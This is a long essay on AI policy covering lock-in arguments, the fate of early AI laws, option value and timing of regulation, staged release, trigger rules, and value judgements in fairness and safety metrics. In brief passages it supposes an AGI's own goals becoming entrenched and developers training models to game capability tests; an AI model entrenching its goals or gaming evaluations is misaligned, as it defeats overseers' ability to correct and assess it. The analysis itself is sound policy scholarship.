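An obvious objection is that many past regimes ended even though their founders expected them to last forever. MacAskill answers that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. The comparison shows that a long period of change can end, but it gives no reason to think that this one will. That depends on whether the third premise is right about what AI can do.

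The fifth premise also requires a government's risk of losing power to shrink quickly from one period of rule to the next. MacAskill describes a government that is very likely to hold power for ten years, uses them to make another 20 likely, then another 40, and so on. Ten such periods would last 10,230 years. If each had a 90% chance of success, the government would have only a 35% chance of surviving all ten, and its chance would fall towards zero as more periods were added. If the chance of failure instead started at 10% and halved each period, the government would have about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely. No past regime can show whether AI would make the risk shrink that quickly.

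A reader of the shorter article asked what would happen if several immortal rulers or AI institutions had conflicting values. They might fight, and something like natural selection might then keep changing which values survive. MacAskill partly anticipates this objection in his essay, where he suggests that one power might dominate the world, or that technology might make territory so easy to defend that the first division of it lasts. Either would answer the objection, but each is a further assumption that could fail.

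Jedlička criticises other AI scenarios for leaving out organised opposition, and this criticism partly applies to MacAskill's argument too. MacAskill does consider rebellion, but he expects advanced AI to let leaders prevent it. Until they have such AI, leaders still depend on human soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse to help build it. Jedlička borrows a historian's image of technology as an open door that people must still decide to walk through.

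Another objection is that nobody yet knows how to give an AGI a fixed goal and confirm that it has kept it. If an attempt failed, the constitution might change, or the AGI's own goals might become entrenched instead, which MacAskill would also count as lock-in. These objections weaken his case that lasting control is likely, but they don't show that it is impossible.

### Have early AI rules locked in?

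Some critics of early regulation worry that the first AI rules will be very hard to remove. Three prominent ones have already changed.

| Rule | Adopted | What happened to it | Had it taken effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI | October 2023 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Yes, in large part |
| Colorado AI Act | May 2024 | The state postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 | No |
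| High-risk duties in the EU's AI Act | June 2024 | The EU postponed them by 12 to 16 months in July 2026 | No |

The executive order lasted less than 15 months. It was the easiest to undo, because a president can revoke a predecessor's order with a signature.

Colorado's law took more effort to change. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026), it was due to take effect in February 2026, and the state later moved the date to 30 June. Ballard Spahr's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes attempts to amend it over two years and three legislative sessions. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), confirms that the new act repeals the 2024 provisions and re-enacts them with different requirements.

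DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that legislators dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that they kept requirements on transparency, documentation and consumer rights. The replacement law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored it, told CBS News (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026) that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of" his time with the original.

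The EU delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties just before most of them were due to apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) dates the change to 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes on the text of the Act.

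According to a draft of the amendment in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), the reasons for the delay were that technical standards were late, the national bodies meant to supervise companies and check their products were also late, and compliance had become more burdensome than legislators had expected.

These cases show that an AI rule does not always lock in as soon as a government adopts it. They are much weaker evidence about rules that have been in use for years, because lock-in grows as people invest in a rule. The EU postponed its high-risk duties because the standards and agencies that might have entrenched them did not yet exist. Colorado replaced its law before companies had spent a year complying with it.

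According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide to the amendment of the EU's AI Act, the EU rolled back nothing already in force and lengthened the list of banned AI practices from eight to ten. This is weak evidence of lock-in, since governments may have kept the bans because they still agreed with them. They were also willing to reconsider duties already in force. The Council's draft would have ended companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI and asked governments to encourage such training instead.

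Colorado replaced its first law, but that law still influenced the new one, which suggests path dependence without lock-in. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* occupies the same part of the state's statutes as the old law and still regulates important decisions about consumers. A state starting from nothing in 2026 might have written something quite different.

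The three rules are also well known partly because they changed, so they can't show how often AI rules survive. A fairer test would follow every AI law that US states enacted in 2025 and record how many were amended or repealed over the next ten years. If repeal became rarer once a law had taken effect, researchers could ask whether rising switching costs explained it. New York City's hiring law is worth studying closely because employers have paid for audits and auditors have built a business on them. If the city tried to replace those audits with a better test, the cost and resistance it met would be direct evidence of switching costs.

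For now, the clearest examples of costly reversal come from physical systems. Spain's railways mostly use a wider track than France's, and Puffert cites an estimate of $5 billion for converting them. AI equipment wears out much faster than a railway, but software, data and skills can tie each new generation of machines to earlier choices, as track width did on the railways. A legislature can repeal an AI rule in one session, but hospitals may still need years to replace the AI systems they adopted while the rule was in force.

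## Acting early, waiting and keeping options open

AI systems and the rules for them can both become harder to change over time, so a government has to decide when to act as well as what to do. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can still change how it develops but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

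Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite this dilemma tend to neglect Collingridge's remedies. He advised societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct, to keep several technical options available, and to favour many small units over a few very large ones.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, reviews forty years of environmental and safety policy and finds that governments have often escaped the dilemma. Sometimes the technology is new but the danger is familiar, as when a new factory process emits a known pollutant. In other cases, the risk is poorly understood but can still be controlled well. Nuclear accidents are too rare for operators to learn much from them, but there are few reactors, competent organisations run them, and engineers can build in several layers of protection. The hardest cases involve newly discovered ways of causing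 harm, risks that depend on how people and governments respond, or broad and loosely defined capabilities.

Hiring software is an easier case, because employers discriminated long before they had software. The most capable AI models fit all three descriptions of a hard case. They are easier to control while only a few companies build them, but that advantage disappears once anyone can download a copy.

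### What waiting is worth

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974, using the example of a proposal to build on a natural area. Building destroys the area permanently, while waiting leaves both choices open as people learn what the area is worth. Arrow and Fisher showed that this counts in favour of waiting even for someone indifferent to risk. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later applied the same reasoning to companies, which can often gain by postponing a factory until they know whether there will be enough customers.

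Suppose there is a 30% chance that a new kind of AI system will do $200 million of harm, and a rule costing $50 million would prevent it. Acting now costs $50 million. Never acting costs 0.3 × 200, or $60 million on average. An analyst who compares only these two options will recommend the rule. But if the government will know in a year whether the danger is real, and can still prevent the harm then, it will need the rule only 30% of the time. Waiting then costs 0.3 × 50, or $15 million on average.

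The later rule might fail, however, because the harm has already spread or because companies that depend on the system block the rule. If q is the probability of failure, and a failed attempt costs nothing beyond the harm itself, the expected cost of waiting in millions of dollars is

0.3 × [(1 − q) × 50 + q × 200] = 15 + 45q

| Chance that the later rule fails | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
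|---|---|---|
| 0% | $15 million | Waiting |
| 30% | $28.5 million | Waiting |
| 78% | $50 million | Neither |
| 90% | $55.5 million | Acting now |
| 100% | $60 million | Acting now |

Waiting is worse than acting now only if q exceeds about 78%. The government can also spend money to lower q, for instance by hiring engineers and drafting the rule in advance. If this cuts q from 90% to 30%, it saves $27 million for a government that would have waited anyway. It saves only $21.5 million for one that would have acted at once, because that government's alternative was the $50 million rule.

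### Irreversible harm and irreversible rules

So far the example assumes that the rule costs the full $50 million even if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Suppose instead that the government can repeal it after a year, when companies have spent only $10 million. Acting now then costs 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 10, or $22 million. If r is the probability that repeal fails, acting now costs 22 + 28r, and it is the cheaper choice when

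45q > 7 + 28r

If repeal is certain to succeed, the government should act now whenever q is above about 16%. If repeal is impossible, the threshold is 78% again. The government therefore has a reason to act early when harm is irreversible and a reason to wait when regulation is. In 2000, Pindyck found the same conflict in environmental policy, where a government may regret either allowing pollution or forcing companies to buy equipment.

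Nuclear power shows how hard it can be to tell which mistake a government has made. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats the industry's safety record as a success, with a single large-scale failure at a commercial reactor in the United States. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, treat the industry's regulation as a warning, writing that regulatory barriers kept nuclear energy too expensive and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution it could have prevented. Both could be right if the rules made reactors safe but also left countries burning coal.

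The example also assumes that a year of waiting reveals the truth. If it reveals nothing, the government faces the same choice between $50 million and $60 million a year later, with less time to act.

### Does delay multiply while precaution only adds?

Kolt and colleagues argue that some AI risks call for action before the evidence is complete. They want regulators to be able to intervene early and on a large scale, keep adjusting their rules, and accept a lower standard of evidence when a danger could spread through connected systems. For example, a regulator might tighten a safety standard after interim results from red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, without waiting for the final report. If a flaw in a popular share-trading program affected more firms than human inspectors could check, regulators might need automated oversight despite its faults.

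They argue for speed because, when a danger spreads quickly, the costs of delay are "often multiplicative", while those of early action are "often linear and additive". The idea comes from a 2021 paper on Covid-19 that one of them co-wrote. Closing a border works best before a virus has crossed it, when officials know least about the virus, so the case for intervening can weaken as the evidence improves.

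Suppose a faulty AI agent has cost ten companies $1 million each, and the number of victims doubles every month. After six months, 640 companies will have lost a total of $640 million. A precaution that stops the spread costs $5 million a month, or $30 million over the same period. It is worth adopting if the chance that the fault spreads this way is above about 5%.

If only 200 companies use the agent, the doubling stops sooner, the damage can't exceed $200 million, and the break-even chance rises to about 16%. The cost of precaution can also compound. Suppose a rule delays by one year a technology whose benefits start at $100 million and grow by 20% a year. Society loses $100 million in the first year and then stays a year behind, which costs $20 million in the second year and $86 million in the tenth.

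The claim is therefore most convincing for a narrow precaution against a fast-spreading fault, such as an extra safeguard on one model. It is much weaker for a general moratorium, or for a harm like biased hiring, which grows roughly in line with the use of the software. Kolt and colleagues accept part of this, since they limit the argument to fast-spreading risks and say that researchers still have to examine it in specific settings. The comparison with a virus also fits models that anyone can download better than models that run on a company's own servers, which the company can switch off, as Anthropic did with Mythos and Fable.

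### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, turn option value into a programme for government. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. Their argument has four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, will arrive within ten years.
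2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology with such important military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the necessary institutions, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

Most of the proposed measures collect information or develop expertise. AI companies would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive details to the government in confidence, and independent auditors would check both. Employees who warned officials about serious dangers would have legal protection. Governments would pay more for technical staff, run their own tests on models and set security standards to stop foreign spies from stealing the models. Agencies, which can act faster than legislatures, would decide which models the rules cover.

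Winter and Bullock also oppose overriding state AI laws before a federal law exists to replace them. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so it would have struggled either to lift the moratorium or to pass a federal law to replace the state ones.

They say the burden on companies would be negligible, and they have some evidence for this in the case of reporting. A rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send the government one email every few months. The companies asked for changes but didn't object to the basic idea. The same case also shows a weakness in the strategy, which is that a government can lose its capacity to regulate as easily as it can repeal a regulation. Officials abandoned the proposal after President Trump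 revoked the executive order behind it.

Their most radical claim is that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on these preparations. They argue that even a 5% chance of a positive effect would justify the cost a thousand times over. But the size of the effect matters too. To break even, a $10 billion programme to prevent a $10 trillion loss has to cut the probability of that loss by 0.1 percentage points, and the next $10 billion has to do the same. Nobody knows whether a particular hiring scheme would achieve this. Political capital is also limited, and a minister who spends it on auditing may have none left for protecting whistleblowers. The argument supports spending much more than governments do now, but they would still need to compare one measure with another.

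Winter and Bullock answer four objections.

- **Regulators with new tools will look for reasons to use them.** They reply that elected politicians can supervise agencies, and that collecting information is hard to abuse. This is more persuasive for reporting duties than for letting an agency decide whom the rules cover.
- **Flexible agency rules bypass the legislature.** They accept the tension but think an unprepared government is more likely to take drastic, undemocratic steps in an emergency.
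- **A government could use its new capacity against its opponents.** They take this seriously enough to leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals. They also suggest forbidding officials to use AI systems that would carry out illegal orders.
- **Private standards are enough.** They reply that someone has to license the private regulators, and that an industry group can't force a reckless company to comply.

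Broughel (2026) warns in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that agencies using AI in their own work may produce better-looking justifications without making better decisions if their incentives stay the same. Similarly, in the worked example, new staff lower q only if a staff shortage would have made the later rule fail. If the obstacle is lobbying or a divided legislature, q does not change.

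Waiting can also make later regulation harder. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that the US government builds up "regulatory debt" when it stretches laws written for other industries to cover AI, much as programmers do when they keep patching old code. They want Congress to create a new expert agency, so they share the aim of building capacity but see more danger in postponing new law. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND also want to preserve long-term options without slowing AI, but mainly by making the United States more resilient to attack by AI-equipped rivals.

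Radical optionality has no test for when preparation should end and regulation begin. A reader of a summary by Bullock (2026) praised it for separating the decision to build capacity from the decision to use it, and called the decision to use it harder. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that the time to regulate had come. He thinks disclosure rules suited 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take. He now wants mandatory testing, with releases blocked or reversed if a model fails, much as regulators treat aircraft.

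Amodei's main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of serious security flaws in software. Two months earlier, Winter and Bullock had cited the same model as a reason to protect whistleblowers. Amodei knows the technology well, but his company would be subject to the law he proposes and might cope with it better than smaller rivals. The disagreement shows why a government that plans to wait should decide beforehand what would lead it to act.

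### Testing on a few people first

Staged release is a middle course that lets a developer learn from real use while few people are exposed. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer that can release an AI product to a limited group before deciding whether to sell it to everyone. The product may harm people who don't use it, and the developer is more optimistic than society about this risk.

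A tax equal to the damage, economists' usual remedy, may not stop a harmful release if the developer underestimates the damage. Suppose a release would earn the developer $50 million, and the regulator expects $100 million of damage but the developer expects only $10 million. If the developer has to pay for whatever damage occurs, it expects a profit of $40 million and goes ahead, although by the regulator's estimate society will lose $50 million. A tax set in advance could correct for the developer's optimism, but only if the regulator knew how optimistic the developer was, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to get a lower tax.

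Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend direct control in two stages. If the expected harm is low, the regulator allows full release at once. Otherwise it limits the number of test users, then approves or withdraws the product when the results arrive. The best number of test users, up to a maximum of κ, is

κ × (αΛN ÷ κ)^(1 ÷ (1 − α))

Here N is the population and κ is the number of users needed to guarantee an informative test. A test with μ users is informative with probability (μ ÷ κ)^α, where α is between 0 and 1. Λ is the expected future benefit per person of being able to release the product after a good result, divided by the expected net harm of giving it to one more person now. This ratio is weighted by how much the future counts.

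With a population of one million, a κ of 10,000, an α of 0.5 and a Λ of 0.01, the regulator should allow 2,500 test users, which gives a 50% chance of revealing the risk. A developer that ignores part of the harm might have a Λ of 0.02 and would want 10,000 test users. The regulator has to set a limit because doubling Λ quadruples the size of the test.

The model assumes that withdrawing the product ends the harm, which is reasonable for a chatbot on a company's servers but not for an AI model that people have already downloaded. Some harms also appear only at scale, so a test with 2,500 users won't reveal what happens when a hundred employers reject the same applicant. The policy is best only by society's estimate of the risk, so a regulator that overestimates the risk will block good products. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that dominant firms might influence the regulator and that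 high compliance costs could stifle innovation.

In a 2024 paper, the economist Joshua Gans argued that learning from use can justify faster adoption, provided that people can reverse it. Acemoglu and Lensman's model, in which faster adoption teaches the planner nothing extra, supports slower adoption. Whether caution means waiting or experimenting therefore depends partly on whether people learn about the technology by using it.

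The closest real policy is the regulatory sandbox. According to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), Britain's financial regulator introduced the first one in 2016, which let qualifying companies test products under supervision with temporary relief from some rules. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI. These schemes mainly help companies that want to take part, so their popularity is weak evidence about how a compulsory limit would work.

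### When the developer knows more than the regulator

In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) consider a regulator with even less information, who doesn't know whether a developer will discover anything, what it will discover, or how fast. Research is irreversible in their model because a discovery, such as how to build a bomb, can't be unlearned. They look for the policy that does best under the least favourable pattern of discovery.

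Their answer is a fixed fee for starting risky research, no extra tax as the research continues, and a hard limit beyond which the developer has to stop. Below the limit, the developer can react to bad news. If it becomes worried enough to stop, the more cautious regulator would want to stop too. The limit protects against cases where the developer grows confident enough to continue but a regulator with the same information would want to stop.

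An absence of disasters can produce this kind of confidence. Suppose a technology has a 30% chance of being harmful and, if it is harmful, a 20% chance of producing a visible warning at each stage of research. After five stages without a warning, the chance that it is harmful has fallen to about 12%. If the developer will continue at anything below 35% but the regulator would accept only 5%, the developer becomes more confident about continuing while the risk to society is still too high. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that under a tax that rises steadily with the amount of research, the result for society can be arbitrarily bad.

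When the regulator can learn too, the best policy raises or lowers the limit only in response to changes in the regulator's own beliefs, not a developer's assurances. This gives a formal reason for Winter and Bullock's emphasis on expertise, because a regulator that can't learn independently is left with a fixed limit. However, a policy designed for the worst pattern of discovery may stop useful research in more ordinary ones. The model also has only one developer, with no foreign rival beyond the regulator's reach.

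### Triggers and expiry dates

An adaptive policy pathway is a plan that sets out what to do now, what to do later, and which measurements should prompt the change. Water planners developed the approach. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan ties later flood defences around London to sea level and other indicators, much as the Lima study did for its later projects. An AI pathway might begin with reporting and add compulsory tests once models reach a stated level of ability. Winter and Bullock suggest "if-then" rules of this kind.

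The trigger has to allow for the time it takes to respond. Suppose models become dangerous when they score 80 on a capability test, scores rise by 5 points a quarter, and a new rule takes a year to bring into force. The trigger then has to be 60. If progress speeds up to 10 points a quarter after that score is reached, models will reach 80 six months before the rule applies. A government that has already drafted the rule and trained its inspectors might need only six months, so at the original speed it could set the trigger at 70 and react to fewer false alarms.

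Each step of a pathway can fail. Officials may miss the signal, because they measure the wrong ability or because developers train their models to do well on the test. Companies may persuade the agency that the trigger doesn't apply to them. Ministers may see the signal and still not act. If the signal, the agency and the ministers each work 80% of the time, independently, the whole sequence succeeds 51% of the time. In the worked example, this makes q 49%, and waiting costs $37 million instead of $15 million.

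Political will may be the weakest part of a policy that relies on triggers. Breese (2026) reported in October, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, that the British government was presenting itself as a leader in AI regulation while struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover. A trigger can't settle that disagreement, because ministers have to agree on a danger before they can choose how to measure it.

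Kolt and colleagues found that prominent AI frameworks include ways to change the rules but don't specify what information should prompt a change. They see advantages in this, since officials can't list every contingency in advance. But it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a change responds to new information or gives in to pressure. When the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties in 2026, it could cite late standards and unprepared agencies, while a critic could cite pressure from industry. If the Act had specified which missing standards would justify a delay, and for how long, both sides could have checked the postponement against those terms.

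Sunset clauses address the opposite danger, that a rule or power will outlast its purpose. They make a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so supporters have to make their case again. But legislatures often renew laws without much scrutiny. The US Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. This fits the economic historian Robert Higgs's 1987 argument that government grows during crises and afterwards shrinks only partway back.

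An expiry date can also end a rule that works. A legislature that passes few laws tends to leave permanent rules in place and let temporary ones lapse, whether or not they are useful. Companies that expect a testing law to lapse may not invest in complying with it, which would make the law look less effective when legislators vote on renewal. An expiry date is more useful if the law also funds an independent evaluation before the deadline and states which results would justify renewal.

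## Value judgements inside technical specifications

Legislators who state in advance which results would justify renewing a law have to define those results in measurable terms, and most AI rules need similar definitions. Legislators write words such as "fair", "safe" and "acceptable", and somebody then has to turn each word into a technical specification, which is a measurable requirement, metric, threshold or test that defines the legal goal in practice. These specifications often contain value judgements that no politician has made, although standard analysis assumes that politicians supply the values and engineers work with facts alone.

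### From a word to a pass mark

Suppose a law allows only "safe" AI models onto the market. The table follows the word through four steps, with invented details.

| Step | One possible answer | The value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret the goal | A safe model doesn't help people to make biological weapons | Which harms count, since this leaves out bad medical advice |
| Choose a metric | The share of dangerous requests that the model refuses | Whether refusing a legitimate researcher counts against the model |
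| Build the test | 1,000 requests in English | Whose misuse to guard against |
| Set the pass mark | 99% refused | How many dangerous answers to tolerate in return for the model's benefits |

Each choice can change whether a model passes. A model that refuses 99.5% of dangerous requests in English and 90% in Swahili passes this test, but it would score under 95% on a test with equal numbers of requests in each language. Some laws use training compute as a proxy for danger instead of requiring a test, which is also a choice of metric.

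New York City's hiring law turned "fair" into a technical measure through similar steps. The audits it requires compare selection rates by sex and race but not by age or disability, so a tool that rejects nearly every applicant over 50 can have an audit that shows no disparities.

The value judgement is easiest to see in the pass mark. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024), a guide for companies that use language models, recommends starting with the risks of the specific use and the "risk appetite" of the business that owns the application. That is sensible when the company's own money is at stake, but the applicants a hiring tool might wrongly reject don't own the business and may be less willing to accept the risk.

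### The argument from inductive risk

Inductive risk is the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this risk makes value judgements unavoidable in science.

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never settles a hypothesis completely.
3. To accept one, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
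4. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. How bad a mistake would be is a value judgement.
6. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner illustrates the fourth premise by comparing a drug with a batch of belt buckles. We want much stronger evidence that the drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that the buckles have no defects.

A simple formula shows how the costs of error set the standard of evidence. Suppose blocking a safe AI model costs society B, releasing a dangerous one costs L, and p is the probability that the model is dangerous. Release has the lower expected cost when p × L is less than (1 − p) × B, or

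p < B ÷ (B + L)

If a wrong release is 9 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the highest acceptable chance that the model is dangerous is 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1%. Two laboratories that agree on a 5% chance of danger could therefore disagree about whether the model is "safe", even if neither has made a scientific mistake.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 by rejecting the first premise. In his view, scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide how to act. Both laboratories would report 5%, and an official would judge how much worse one kind of error would be than the other. The same report could then serve several decisions that might call for different limits, such as whether to release the model to everyone and whether to release it only to hospitals.

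Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports 5% has accepted the claim that 5% is the right figure, and that evidence doesn't settle that claim either. A follower of Jeffrey can answer that having a degree of belief is not the same as accepting a hypothesis about it. This answer works for a person consulting their own beliefs, but less well for a published test result, because a laboratory has to decide when it has tested enough to publish a number that others will rely on.

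The philosopher Heather Douglas strengthened Rudner's case in 2000 by pointing out that value judgements enter before anyone calculates a probability. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers, from a study of the pollutant dioxin, disagreed about which rats had cancer. Counting the borderline slides as cancer makes missing a danger less likely but a needless ban more likely, so how someone classifies them can depend on which error they fear more. AI tests have borderline cases too. If a model fully answers 20 of 1,000 dangerous requests and partly answers another 30, its failure rate is 2% or 5%, depending on whether partial answers count as failures.

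Jeffrey's defenders can say that the laboratory should publish both figures. That is good advice for one ambiguity, but a test with ten yes-or-no choices has 1,024 possible versions, and somebody has to decide which to report. So Jeffrey's division of labour is worth trying for the largest choices, above all the pass mark, but it can't remove every value judgement from the laboratory. The judgements that remain don't entitle scientists to believe what they like. Douglas held that values may influence how much evidence is enough, but that wanting a claim to be true is never evidence for it.

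The same issue arises when nobody is making an immediate decision. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict how children's lives would turn out, in which even the best models did poorly. If researchers wrongly conclude that lives are hard to predict, governments may pass up policies that would have helped. If they wrongly conclude that lives are easy to predict, governments may waste money on algorithms and harm the people they meant to help. Researchers have to weigh these two mistakes when deciding how firmly to state the result.

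### Words that describe and judge at once

Hilary Putnam, another American philosopher, based a different objection to separating facts from values on the words people use. A historian who calls a king cruel both describes what the king did and condemns it. Philosophers call words like "cruel" thick concepts.

Putnam argued that "cruel" can't be split into a description, "causes great suffering", and a separate judgement that this is wrong, because the description picks out the wrong cases. Surgeons caused terrible pain before anaesthetics existed, but that didn't make them cruel. To apply the word correctly to a new case, a person has to understand the moral point of using it.

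"Fair", "safe", "harmful" and "intelligent" are thick concepts. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2022) compares AI benchmarks with IQ tests and argues that both contain ethical choices about which tasks matter. Technical specifications also involve value judgements. Anyone can calculate an impact ratio without holding a view about justice, but saying that a ratio of 0.85 makes a tool fair is a moral claim that the calculation doesn't support.

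Putnam thought the distinction between facts and values was useful for some purposes, and he did not conclude that facts are a matter of taste. He thought people can reason about values as well as about facts. On that view, a committee choosing a fairness metric can make a better or worse choice, and should have to give its reasons.

### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

COMPAS is software that scores how likely American defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, its maker, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups.

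Both were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the difference in errors follows from the equality Northpointe described whenever the groups reoffend at different rates. The proof needs four quantities:

- The base rate, p, is the share of a group who will reoffend.
- The precision, PPV, is the share of people rated high-risk who do reoffend.
- The false-negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the software misses.
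- The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly rates high-risk.

In a group of N people, the software correctly flags p × N × (1 − FNR) reoffenders. For each of them, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV other people. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N people who won't reoffend gives

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same share of missed cases, only the first term differs between them, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false-positive rate. The next table gives an example with 80% precision and 30% of cases missed.

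| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Will reoffend | 800 (50%) | 320 (20%) |
| Reoffenders flagged | 560 | 224 |
| Others flagged by mistake | 140 | 56 |
| Precision | 560 of 700, or 80% | 224 of 280, or 80% |
| False-positive rate | 140 of 800, or 17.5% | 56 of 1,280, or 4.4% |

A person in group A who would never reoffend is four times as likely to be rated high-risk as a similar person in group B. Better programming within these limits can't change that, and every way of closing the gap makes someone worse off. One option is to raise group B's false-positive rate to 17.5% while still missing 30% of reoffenders in both groups. This would wrongly flag another 168 people and reduce precision in group B to 50%. Another is to lower group A's false-positive rate to 4.4% while keeping precision at 80%, which would mean missing 82.5% of that group's reoffenders.

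The choice of metric therefore determines whether the software's mistakes fall on innocent defendants in group A, innocent defendants in group B, or future victims of crime. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) examines a close relative of equal precision. To answer the question in its title, it first has to stipulate a moral definition of unfairness as wrongful discrimination.

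Choosing the cut-off for "high-risk" requires another value judgement. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. By the formula for releasing an AI model, a court should flag anyone whose chance of reoffending is above 28% if it accepts the low estimate, or above 6% if it accepts the high one.

In the Florida data that Chouldechova used, covering 6,150 defendants, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the software had been equally precise for both groups and had missed the same share of reoffenders in each, those base rates alone would have made the false-positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap was wider, largely because the software missed a smaller share of black reoffenders. The base rates are open to dispute because police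 records show whom officers arrested, not everyone who committed a crime.

### When the conflict disappears

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for risk scores, except when the groups have equal base rates or the software predicts perfectly. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) finds the same exceptions for precision and error rates. It warns that people misread such theorems to mean that meeting both criteria is only very difficult, when it is impossible outside these exceptions.

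The theorem applies to exact equality, which few regulators would demand. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) shows that many models can satisfy several fairness measures at once if the criteria are relaxed slightly. If group B's base rate were 45% instead of 20%, its false-positive rate would be 14.3%, about three points below group A's, and a regulator that tolerated a five-point gap would see no conflict. At 20%, the gap is 13 points, so the conflict remains. The theorem is therefore a poor reason to give up on fairness where groups differ little, but someone must still decide how large a gap to tolerate, which is also a value judgement.

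### "Acceptable" risk in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to reduce the risks they find until the remaining, or residual, risk is "judged acceptable". *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) points out that the Act does not fully determine the principles for that judgement. The paper also distinguishes acceptance (whether people put up with a risk) from acceptability (whether they should have to). For example, applicants who don't know that hiring software rejected them won't complain, so its supplier could point to their silence as acceptance even if the risk was unacceptable.

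The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and counts harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) reports that neither the Commission's 2021 impact assessment nor its later guidelines provide a method for calculating risk. "Combination" is also open to interpretation. Suppose one system has a 10% chance of a harm that scores 10 for severity, and another has a 0.1% chance of a harm that scores 500. Multiplying probability by severity gives 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the first looks riskier. The second would get more attention under the severity-first approach that Gasiola and colleagues find in the Act.

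Some legal scholars think putting a number on a fundamental right is a contradiction in terms. Gasiola and colleagues disagree, because the EU AI Act already weighs rights against other aims. For example, it bans software that infers workers' emotions but makes an exception for medical and safety uses. They accept that the choice of method is political, and are mainly concerned with who makes it. A supplier of a system on the Act's high-risk list can avoid most duties by judging that the system poses no significant risk, which invites what they call "risk hacking".

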